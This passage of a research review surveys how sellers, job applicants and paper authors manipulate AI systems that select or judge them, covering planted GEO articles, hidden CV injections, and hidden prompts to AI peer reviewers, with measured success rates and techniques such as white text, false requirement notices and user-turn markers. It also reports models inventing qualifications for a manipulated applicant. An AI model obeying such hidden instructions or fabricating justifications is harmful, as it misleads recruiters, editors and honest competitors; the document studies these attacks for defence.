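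Li and colleagues tested seven automated rewriting methods on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attacker rewrites one of ten candidate pages without changing its facts, aiming to get the page selected and cited and to influence the answer. A small ranking model then chooses five of the ten pages, and the large model writes an answer with citations. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 50.32% of cases on average and 45.45% on GPT-5.5. The rewritten page had to be chosen as one of the five, but it was already among the ten candidates when the test began. Newer models can evidently still be steered this way, at least in a simulated search.

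### What shopping agents reward

Sellers can reach a shopping agent more easily on a single store's website, because the store has already put the product on the page. It is still unclear how much the seller's wording affects the agent's choice, compared with price, reviews and the store's layout decisions.

Allouah and colleagues measured this in their mock store in 2025. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to look at the page and buy one. In every trial, the researchers randomized the products' order, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because chance decided which product got each advantage, any consistent difference in the agent's choices must be an effect of that advantage.

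They summarised the results in a standard model of choice. Each product j has a score U, a weighted sum of its features, and the agent's chance of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)].

The weights come from the agent's purchases. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label, which represents the store's endorsement, adds 1.06 to a product's score. That multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its odds to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%. The same label raised a 10% chance to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

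A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Advertising can still be worthwhile, since a sponsored product usually gets a better place on the page. Claims that only a few items were left had no effect or made the agents slightly less likely to choose the product.

The same weights show how much more a seller could charge for a product with a given advantage without losing sales.

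| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| An extra 0.1 of a star | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The store controls the first two of these, and customers are supposed to control the others. A seller who wants to cheat might therefore do better with fake reviews than with clever wording.

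In a further experiment by Allouah and colleagues, however, wording did affect the agent's choices. They first had an agent shop 200 times to measure each product's market share, then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a picture of the page and every competitor's market share, and asked it to improve the product's description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The agent then shopped another 200 times, with the products shown in the same sequence of random arrangements as before.

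The edited product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the change was not statistically significant in 75% of the combinations of product type and agent. The gains came from a few large jumps. With GPT-4.1, a mousepad gained 21.8 points and an office lamp 16.3, which together contribute about 4.8 points of the 5.6-point average across all eight product types. With Claude, the gains for a phone cover and a pack of toilet paper account for more than the entire average, so the other six products must have lost a little between them.

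A seller should therefore expect a single rewrite to make no difference in most cases but to help a great deal in a few. The rewriting model was instructed to stay truthful, so the experiment measures the effect of permitted edits. An attacker who invented features or kept testing new versions might gain more.

Any advantage may also be short-lived. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and market shares shifted considerably. The models in these experiments are more than a year old, so the individual percentages are unlikely to hold for the agents people use at the end of 2026.

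### Markets where the seller also has an agent

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market where sellers can respond to buyers, which they couldn't do in the mock store. In the main experiments, agents for up to 100 customers looked for Mexican food among as many as 300 restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searched for suitable restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

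The customer's benefit from an order was

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is what the customer's wishes are worth in dollars, set at twice the average price of the dishes. F is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. An agent that settles for the wrong restaurant therefore leaves its customer with a loss.

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues gave restaurants fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or instruction injections. The harshest injection imitated an emergency message and accused competitors of crimes and disease outbreaks. They report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

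Every model had a severe bias towards the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a handful of restaurants, however many they could see. In a market like this, a seller may be able to beat a better competitor by answering first, so it has less need to manipulate its description.

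### A market in planted recommendations

Sellers in China can hire a GEO agency to write articles praising their products. The agency publishes the articles through accounts it controls, on platforms that AI assistants search. The articles look like independent rankings, but they are still self-descriptions because the seller pays for them.

The clearest evidence that these services can work is the March 2026 edition of China's national consumer-rights television broadcast. It showed one service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend a nonexistent product as the best of its kind. Since no real customer or reviewer could have praised the product, the planted articles are the only plausible cause. But this was one staged case, so it doesn't show how often the service works for a real brand with real competitors.

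In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid an agency to promote a fictitious company so they could measure one such operation from the inside. They noted which accounts published the articles, then searched those accounts' other articles for the names of more clients. This led them to more accounts writing about the same clients. They kept the accounts that appeared to be coordinated, for example because they copied headlines or posted about the same brand on the same day.

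This led to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. In the 1,985 accounts they analysed, they counted 466,357 articles as paid promotion. The count is an estimate, since the only articles they knew to be paid for were the two they had bought. A person who checked a sample of 153 agreed with the classification 89% of the time.

The articles mostly promoted ordinary products, such as bicycles, cat food and face masks, but some promoted products where bad advice can do real harm, such as liver pills, loans and stock tips. Hardly any people read the articles. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers. Rankings and buying guides grew from 16% of the promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

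In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants nine shopping and service questions that the network's articles targeted. Of the pages the assistants cited, 4.5% came directly from the network's accounts. The share rises to 7.2% when copies on other websites are included, and to 20% when every page that mentioned the client is counted, though the last figure includes genuine news and reviews. These shares don't apply to AI search in general, because the researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence.

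The assistants differed widely in how often they cited the network. About 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin came directly from it, mostly through a publishing platform that Baidu owns. The researchers could not trace any page cited by ChatGPT to the network's accounts or to copies of their articles. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini using older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current versions may behave differently.

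A citation doesn't show that the article changed the recommendation. In a larger set of questions about 14 clients, eight of the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. Without comparable answers from a setting where the paid articles don't exist, nobody can tell how many of those mentions the articles caused. In the first set of questions, answers named the client far more often when a cited page named it too (59%) than when none did (15%), but a well-known brand would show the same pattern without paid articles.

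Some of the findings count against a strong effect. Clients who published more articles weren't named more often, and a separate check on 40 other clients found no relation either. The assistants named the client in nearly every answer in some categories and almost never in others. Tang and colleagues write in their summary that the work demonstrates that these placements are effective, but they later describe all their findings about the assistants as associations, a more cautious description that their data support better.

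One case comes closer to showing influence because its wording is distinctive. Since June 2024, a network of 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles about a client's bicycle brand, many of them describing a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's articles. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Still, the researchers couldn't establish which page the phrase had come from, or who had copied whom.

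The agencies also advertise themselves through the network. When the researchers asked the assistants which GEO agencies were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes. The network was less effective at hiding bad publicity. It had published articles defending a stock-advisory firm that regulators had penalised, but 19 of 25 answers about the firm's reliability still mentioned the penalty.

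The March broadcast used ranked lists as its main example, and the network published fewer of them afterward. Their share of its promotional articles on Bilibili fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while headlines phrased as a shopper's question became more common. The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until the first days of September, then dropped nearly all of them at once. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

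## Do hidden messages in CVs work, and how common are they?

A job applicant controls only one document, while the bicycle brand had 188 accounts. Even so, videos and forum posts recommend that applicants hide a message to the AI in white text. Researchers can run experiments to test whether such a message moves an applicant up a list, and count the messages in real CVs to see how many people try it.

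### Ten nearly identical applicants

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, wrote ten CVs from one template for a real advertisement for an IT support job that required at least five years' experience. A model ranked the CVs from best to worst. The researchers then added one sentence to one CV, near the top or the bottom, and measured how far the applicant moved in the ranking.

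They tried two sentences, neither of which added a qualification. The first praised the applicant as exceptionally well qualified. The second was an instruction injection, which told the model to rate the applicant above all the others regardless of what was in the CV. The models received plain text, so it made no difference whether a human could see the sentence.

The team ran each test 100 times on GPT-4o-mini and on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025, shuffling the CVs each time. In one pool of ten applicants, everyone had five years' experience. In the other pool of ten, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows the average number of places the applicant gained and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the applicant rose.

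| Who adds the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal applicants | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| A stronger applicant in the mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| A weaker applicant in the mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

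The average place in a list of ten is 5.5, so an applicant who always moved to the top would gain 4.5 places on average. With equal applicants, both sentences produced close to that maximum gain in DeepSeek's rankings. In GPT-4o-mini's rankings, the praise mostly had no effect, but the command often worked. GPT-4o-mini's two figures for praise are hard to reconcile, because an average gain of 0.6 places from only 7% of runs requires an average climb of nearly nine places in those runs, and nine is the most a list of ten allows.

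Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the effect on average, and that a weaker applicant can occasionally overtake a stronger one. "Occasionally" understates the effect of commands on DeepSeek. Without a command, the five weaker applicants average eighth place at worst, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the one with the command at about 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Averaged over stronger and weaker applicants, the command gained as many places in the mixed pool as in the equal one. For DeepSeek, differences in quality seem to have weakened only praise, which lost almost half its effect in the mixed pool.

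### When several applicants add the same sentence

Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to between one and all ten of the equal CVs, with 30 runs for each combination. On DeepSeek, the average gain shrank steadily as more CVs included the sentence. On GPT-4o-mini, the gain from the command shrank in the same way, while praise had little effect regardless of how many CVs included it.

Most of this decline is unavoidable, as it was when several sellers rewrote their descriptions at once. Suppose that the model obeys every message and gives the top k places to the k applicants who added one. Their average place is then (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is

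5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2.

That is 4.5 places for one applicant, 2.5 for five and nothing for ten. A shrinking gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has become harder to manipulate.

On DeepSeek, however, the share of applicants who rose fell further than this arithmetic explains, approaching zero once about eight of the ten had added the sentence. If the model had still ranked those eight above the two honest applicants and otherwise kept its original order, about two-thirds of the eight would have climbed at least one place. The sentence seems to have lost much of its influence once most CVs contained it.

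In the mixed pool, Baxi and colleagues let only the stronger or only the weaker applicants add the sentence. The gains again shrank as more of the group added it. With the command, the gains started out larger for the weaker group.

The size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring. The experiment covers one job, and the CVs differ in quality only by years of experience. Real CVs differ in many other ways, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of an added sentence. The researchers also measured only the ranking and didn't simulate a shortlist or a recruiter reading the CVs. Real applicants could also write longer messages tailored to the job.

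### Keywords, invented jobs and false notices

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of hidden text, using 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The model rated one applicant at a time as "no match", "potential match" or "strong match". An attack succeeded if the rating was higher than the original profile's.

Besides a command, they tried two forms of data injection (keywords taken from the advertisement and an invented job) and a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They tested twelve models or model settings from 2024 and 2025. The table lists GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini at their lowest reasoning setting separately because their results differed so much from the rest.

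| Hidden text | Success on the other ten | GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 7–23% | 94% | 82% |
| Command | 8–39% | 92% | 83% |
| Invented job | 17–46% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| False notice about the requirements | 33–98% | 96% | nearly 100% |

Keywords were usually the weakest, and the false notice was nearly always the strongest. Some of the notices also told the model to treat every applicant as a strong match, so they were partly commands.

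The results for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning call for some caution. GPT-5 Mini's success rates were nearly the same for all four kinds of text, while most other models' rates varied widely, so something besides the hidden text may have raised GPT-5 Mini's rates. With high reasoning, its average success rate fell from about 95% to about 21%.

Mu and colleagues also asked three people with experience of hiring in software to judge 61 of the pairs. The three agreed fully on only 20, which shows that screening is subjective even without manipulation. In 19 of those 20, they judged the applicant unsuitable. Averaged over all models and attacks, the models rated 5% of these applicants as a potential or strong match before an attack and 42% after one. The sample is small, but hidden text evidently helped applicants who were not borderline.

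### Newer models and their explanations

Some stronger models resist simple commands well. In *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), models graded student essays and research papers about 40,000 times, with and without a hidden demand for full marks. The demand raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. It barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, from the same period, gained more than ten points when a long demand appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a long paper.

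Grading a paper against fixed criteria is different from ranking CVs. But Baxi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models they used, probably overstate the risk with the best current models. GPT-5.2 resisted when grading papers, even with reasoning turned off, whereas GPT-5 at minimal reasoning did not resist in the CV tests. OpenAI may have improved the model, or the difference may be due to the task.

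Recent models can still be vulnerable, though. Roy and colleagues tested 2026 models and found that requests embedded in CVs succeeded up to about 96% of the time without safeguards. The rate fell below 6% when the prompt marked off the CV as evidence and stated who could change the rules.

A recruiter who reads the model's explanation may not notice anything wrong. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, gave two versions of Qwen3 30B, an open-weight model from 2025, three fictional applicants for a data science job. One had a doctorate in a relevant field, while another had a business degree and had only worked as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose the applicant with the doctorate until Wirth hid a command in the cashier's CV, and then both recommended the cashier. The version that answered directly made up technical experience for the cashier. The version that reasoned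 first wrote that the cashier, a native German speaker, would fit in best at the company in Mannheim. A recruiter could disprove the made-up experience by checking the CV, but the argument about fit contained no obvious falsehood.

Wirth showed failures that can occur but did not measure how often they do. Wanjura and colleagues counted how often models mentioned an injection. The three stronger model families usually resisted injections but mentioned them in only 1.4% of gradings.

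### What applicants and recruiters say

None of these experiments used a commercial hiring product, and the evidence from real applications is anecdotal. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a New York Times article from October 2025, describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications with an ordinary CV. After adding hidden prompts, she got six from about 30, and then a job. A London consultant who used a hidden prompt received five interview invitations within days, although at least one recruiter found the prompt and rejected him. A third applicant, whose hidden message was discovered by a recruiter, didn't get the job.

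The Ohio Employer Law Blog post *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) mentions an applicant on Reddit who reported getting an interview within 24 hours of hiding a command. The post leaves open whether the command was responsible.

The graduate's case shows why. If each application had the same chance of success, luck would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 times. But many people have tried the trick, and those who get a sudden run of interviews have more reason to talk about it. The graduate also sent the second batch of applications later, to other employers, who may have been more interested in her anyway. Nobody knows how many of those employers used a language model. In a fair test, researchers would send matched CVs, with and without the message, to randomly chosen employers.

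Recruiters and software experts mostly doubt that the trick works. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) quotes Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, who considered the odds of success acceptable two years earlier but now calls them "incredibly slim". His company extracts only the parts of a CV that it considers relevant. A recruiting consultant told Dodds that screening software usually makes hidden text visible to the recruiter. Many employers also ask fixed eligibility questions, which a hidden message can't answer. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) reports similar warnings from recruiters.

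These people know the software better than most applicants do, but they have an interest in discouraging the practice, and they can't count the messages they miss. According to The Star, ManpowerGroup discovered some prompts only after they had got through. One recruiter told the newspaper that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicant each time.

### Hidden text in 200,000 real CVs

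Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the research. Of these, 83,277 came from its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 went back to July 2019 and came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, which collect and sort applications. The researchers used a detector to search for text that readers couldn't see, and a language model to assess whether the text was an attempt at manipulation.

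The detector flagged 993 CVs in the first collection (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%). A manual check suggested that about 86% of the flagged CVs in the first collection were real cases. The researchers call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed others. They found no hidden text in a sample of 100 seemingly clean CVs, but even if 3% of such CVs contained it, a sample that small would include none about one time in twenty. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

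Commands were rare. Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the first collection and 95.7% in the second, which leaves about 140 CVs with a command, or one in 1,400. Applicants most often hid lists of skills, but some hid work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the hidden qualifications were real. They found none of the meaningless strings that gradient methods produce.

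So most applicants were using the method that had the least effect in the tests by Mu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many hiring systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, then match keywords, and a command may be lost in the process. Hidden keywords could still help with keyword matching, even if they have little effect on a language model that reads the whole CV.

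The history supports this explanation. From late 2019 to the end of 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs in the longer collection contained hidden text. The earliest of these applicants can't have been writing for ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the applicant-matching collection, the rate fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0% between mid-2024 and late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity first encouraged applicants and that fear of getting caught later deterred some of them, but they didn't test either idea.

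However, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, describes the trend as accelerating, with a sevenfold increase in the number of CVs containing hidden messages between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share of CVs containing them fell by a third over that period, the total number of CVs must have grown about tenfold. Employers did have more of these CVs to deal with, but the average applicant had become less likely to send one.

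The practice occurred across different groups of applicants. Technology had the most cases because so many applicants worked in it, but its rate was close to average. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. The rate among people with doctorates was only about 0.6%, but that figure is based on twelve flagged CVs across the two collections.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcomes. Their data contained no hiring decisions, and they chose not to experiment on live systems because that could have harmed applicants. Some applicants may not have known that their CVs contained hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that it may have come with a CV template.

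### Why other counts are higher

Greenhouse, whose hiring software handles about 300 million applications a year, also put the share at 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025. The Star reports that ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the 10% applied to CVs scanned with a new system, and that the share of all the company's CVs was probably in single digits.

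The rate also depends on what is counted. ManpowerGroup's figure is for hidden text, which may not be an attempt to manipulate anything. In the hireEZ study, the search for invisible text flagged about 2% of CVs, and the language model rejected roughly half of those as false alarms, commonly decorative lettering or leftover watermarks. Counting all invisible text would have roughly doubled the rate, which isn't enough to explain a tenfold difference. The companies also receive CVs from different people and through different channels. Leaming noted that recruiters and services that send out CVs may add hidden text themselves, since some of them earn money when an applicant succeeds.

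Surveys give much higher numbers. In a Greenhouse survey of 1,200 US job seekers, 41% admitted to using prompt injections, and 52% of the others were considering it. This figure and the 1% of CVs can both be right, because the survey counts people who have ever done it, and many people send dozens of applications. If 41% of applicants had each used hidden text in one application out of forty, about 1% of all applications would contain it. Some respondents may also have thought that "prompt injections" included ordinary keywords. Greenhouse also surveyed employers, and Fortune (2025) reports that 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively. That figure is even harder to compare, because it includes reading from AI-written scripts and appearing as deepfakes.

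The difference between 1% and 10% may matter little to an applicant considering the trick. In a pool of 100 applicants, about one CV or about ten would contain hidden text. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, the gain was largest when one CV in ten contained the added sentence, so neither rate is close to the level at which the messages cancelled each other out.

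## What happened when authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers?

Researchers who submit a paper are in a similar position to job applicants. In peer review, other researchers read the paper, score it and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to review the paper, the model becomes the selector, and the paper is the self-description. Many journals and conferences forbid this, so an author who hides a message to the model can claim that it affects only reviewers who cheat.

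On 1 July 2025, the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers*. iAfrica lists Waseda, KAIST, Columbia and the University of Washington among the institutions. The 17 papers, mostly in computer science, were all preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review) on the online archive arXiv. The instructions were in white or tiny letters.

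The authors had probably forgotten to remove the hidden instructions from the versions they posted on arXiv. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano explains that conferences receive a finished PDF, while arXiv encourages authors to upload the source files, which anyone can download. These files show the commands that turn text white. Some authors deleted the instructions in later versions, but arXiv keeps the earlier versions.

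*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports a search on 7 July 2025 that found 18 papers with hidden prompts of four types. In ten papers, the prompt told the model to write a positive review, and in two of these it also told the model not to mention any negatives. In three others, it told the model to recommend acceptance, and in two more it told the model to do both: write a positive review and recommend acceptance. The prompts in the last three papers outlined the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no hidden prompts on four other preprint sites or in published papers.

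The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched for specific phrases and could find only prompts that authors had left in a public version. Lin also takes the near-identical wording as a sign that authors copied from one another. This is plausible, since one author told Mamano that the idea came from a post on X, but the similarity may partly result from the search, which would mostly find papers that share the phrases Lin chose.

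### The trap defence

One Waseda professor defended the prompts as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite the bans. The anonymous author whom Mamano interviewed gave a similar defence, believing that a reviewer had used a chatbot to reject an earlier paper and that the editors had not assigned anyone else. The author compared a hidden prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules.

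Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral or obviously harmful instruction, such as telling the model to review a different paper. All 18 papers instead contained prompts that would help their authors. The hot sauce comparison fails for the same reason. Hot sauce hurts the thief, but a demand for praise does nothing to the lazy reviewer and gives the author an advantage over everyone else who submitted a paper.

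When Mamano asked about neutral prompts, the author said they had not considered one at the time but would use one in hindsight. They thought, though, that a reviewer who noticed it could easily get around it. That objection is fair for an instruction that produces an obviously useless review, but it doesn't apply to one that makes the model include something inconspicuous, such as an invented citation, which the author can look for later.

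Lin's search is limited here too, because searching for demands for a positive review won't find neutral traps. The result therefore doesn't show how many authors set them. It is still a good reply to the people who wrote these 18 papers. Lin calls what they did a questionable research practice, which is less serious than misconduct, because their motives may have ranged from thoughtless copying to deliberate manipulation.

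The defence also depends on a ban on AI reviewing, which not every journal or conference has. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Since its 2026 edition, the AAAI conference has given every paper an official AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. A hidden prompt could affect that AI review even if no reviewer broke a rule.

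### Would those prompts have worked?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, copied one real prompt of each type into 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They hid each prompt in small white letters at the bottom of the last page. Five models then scored each paper three times on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each prompt changed the average score.

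| Hidden prompt | Papers Lin found | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | −0.11 | +0.67 | +0.05 | +1.20 | +2.38 |
| Accept the paper | 3 | +0.04 | +0.93 | +0.82 | +0.79 | +0.89 |
| Both demands | 2 | +1.91 | +2.80 | +0.20 | +1.46 | +3.54 |
| Outline of the review | 3 | +0.68 | +1.39 | +1.24 | +0.81 | +2.98 |
| Score with no prompt | | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 6.38 | 6.07 |

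The most common type of hidden instruction had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The combined prompt brought DeepSeek-V3's average score to 9.86 but had little effect on GPT-5, which responded most to the outline. An author who didn't know which model a reviewer would use therefore couldn't know which prompt to choose.

Authors can, however, test their prompts on popular chatbots before submitting, which few job applicants can do with an employer's software. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by having a model read each review and improve the hidden prompt, for up to three rounds. Average scores rose to at least 9.7 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B, but only to about 7 on GPT-5.

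In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues tested five prompt wordings from the real manuscripts on GPT-4o and found no measurable effect. Their conclusion that the prompts did not meaningfully affect peer review goes too far, because they used only one model and two papers, and Zhou and colleagues later found large effects on other models. But nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers benefited. Any benefit would depend on whether a reviewer used a chatbot, which one it was, and how much that review influenced the decision.

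Collu and colleagues also wrote stronger prompts of their own. They suspected that the real ones had failed partly because the model treated them as part of the paper, so before the hidden text they put a marker that software uses to show where a user's message begins. On 26 papers that ICLR had rejected, their best prompt raised GPT-4o's average score from 7.93 to 9.79. On two of those papers, it raised the score from 6.40 to 9.39 with o3, but only from 7.23 to 7.78 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a related test on GPT-4o, a hidden request for odd characters worked in over 90% of reviews with the marker and almost never without it. The prompts that Zhou and colleagues used worked on some models without such a marker.

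The reviewer's request can also matter. In an informal test by Lin, hidden prompts did not change the output when the reviewer explicitly asked the AI for criticism.

### Asking for a bad review

GPT-4o gave rejected papers an average score of nearly 8 out of 10 even without hidden instructions. That leaves little room for an instruction to praise the paper to raise its score, so a small increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the instruction. Authors wouldn't want a low score, but asking for one is a better test of how far the hidden text controls the model.

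Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested requests for high scores and requests for low scores on 1,000 ICLR 2024 papers with ten models. Among human reviewers' scores, 43% were on the accepting side of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accepting scores to 94% of papers without an added request, 100% with a request for high scores and 0% with a request for low ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 54%, 100% and 0%.

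These results probably overstate what hidden text can do. In the main experiment, the request came before the paper in the user's message, so a model could reasonably have treated it as the reviewer's own instruction. Keuper confirmed in a separate check that common PDF software extracts white and tiny text.

For *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025), researchers hid a demand for rejection and a low score at the bottom of the first page in the PDFs of 484 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had accepted. They wrote the demand in English and used machine translation to produce Japanese, Chinese and Arabic versions. The average score from Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, fell on a ten-point scale by 6.16 points with the English text, 5.20 with the Japanese, 4.20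 with the Chinese and 0.05 with the Arabic.

Theocharopoulos and colleagues think the Arabic text failed because developers train models to follow instructions mainly in English. Their experiment used only one model and one hidden sentence, so it can't test that explanation. The researchers also gave the model only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, so the hidden sentence made up a larger share of the text than it would in a full paper.

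### Newer models

The most useful test of newer models is *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026), in which twelve models reviewed 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. The researchers hid a demand for a positive review at the start of each paper by altering the font, so that a person saw something harmless, such as a copyright notice, while software extracted the demand. They then looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8.

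With Gemini 3 Flash, about 74% of these papers got a higher score, and 63% to 69%, depending on the conference, reached 8 or more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to influence. Scores rose for only 9.5% of papers with GPT-5.4 and for 9% to 13% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Even these increases may be partly due to chance, because Li and colleagues don't report how many scores fell. Keuper had speculated that models which follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that this isn't always true.

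The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, though. Gemini 3 Flash had already scored about 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers at 8 or higher, so the hidden text could raise only the remaining 13% to that level. GPT-5.4 had scored 96% of the same papers below 8, and many of them would have needed a much larger increase to reach 8.

A model that resists one fixed sentence may still be vulnerable to a better attack. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) first tested simple hidden sentences on 100 ICLR 2025 papers with five older models, and the average rating the models gave rose from 5.72 to 7.33. They then trained a model to write hidden prompts tailored to each paper, and report that these prompts also worked on GPT-5.4.

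Scores may also understate the effect. *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) tested systems built specifically to review papers. Injected text strongly influenced the reviews from every system, but some of the scores changed only mildly. A human editor who reads the review could still form too favorable a view of the paper.

### ICML's rules for authors

ICML learned of the hidden prompts in July 2025, after it had chosen the papers for that year's conference. A preliminary search found them in a handful of the accepted papers. ICML reported the authors to its board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

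In its *Publication Ethics*, ICML calls it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt intended to get a favorable review from a language model. ICML banned its reviewers from using such models that year, but didn't accept the ban as an excuse. It compared hiding a prompt to bribery, since an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. The comparison answers the hot sauce defence well, because ICML is judging authors by what they were trying to get. For the same reason, ICML allows hidden prompts that only detect whether a reviewer used a model.

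The rules for 2026 are stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection. If a paper breaks this rule, the organisers may reject every submission by any of its authors, even those who did not know about the prompt. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn the heads of research groups in particular, since their names may be on many papers. The author Mamano interviewed had added a prompt without consulting the co-authors, and a conference then rejected that paper. Under the 2026 rules, the co-authors could have lost their other papers too. In February 2026, ICML confirmed that it would still not penalise authors whose prompts only detect the use of language models.

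### How ICML set its own trap

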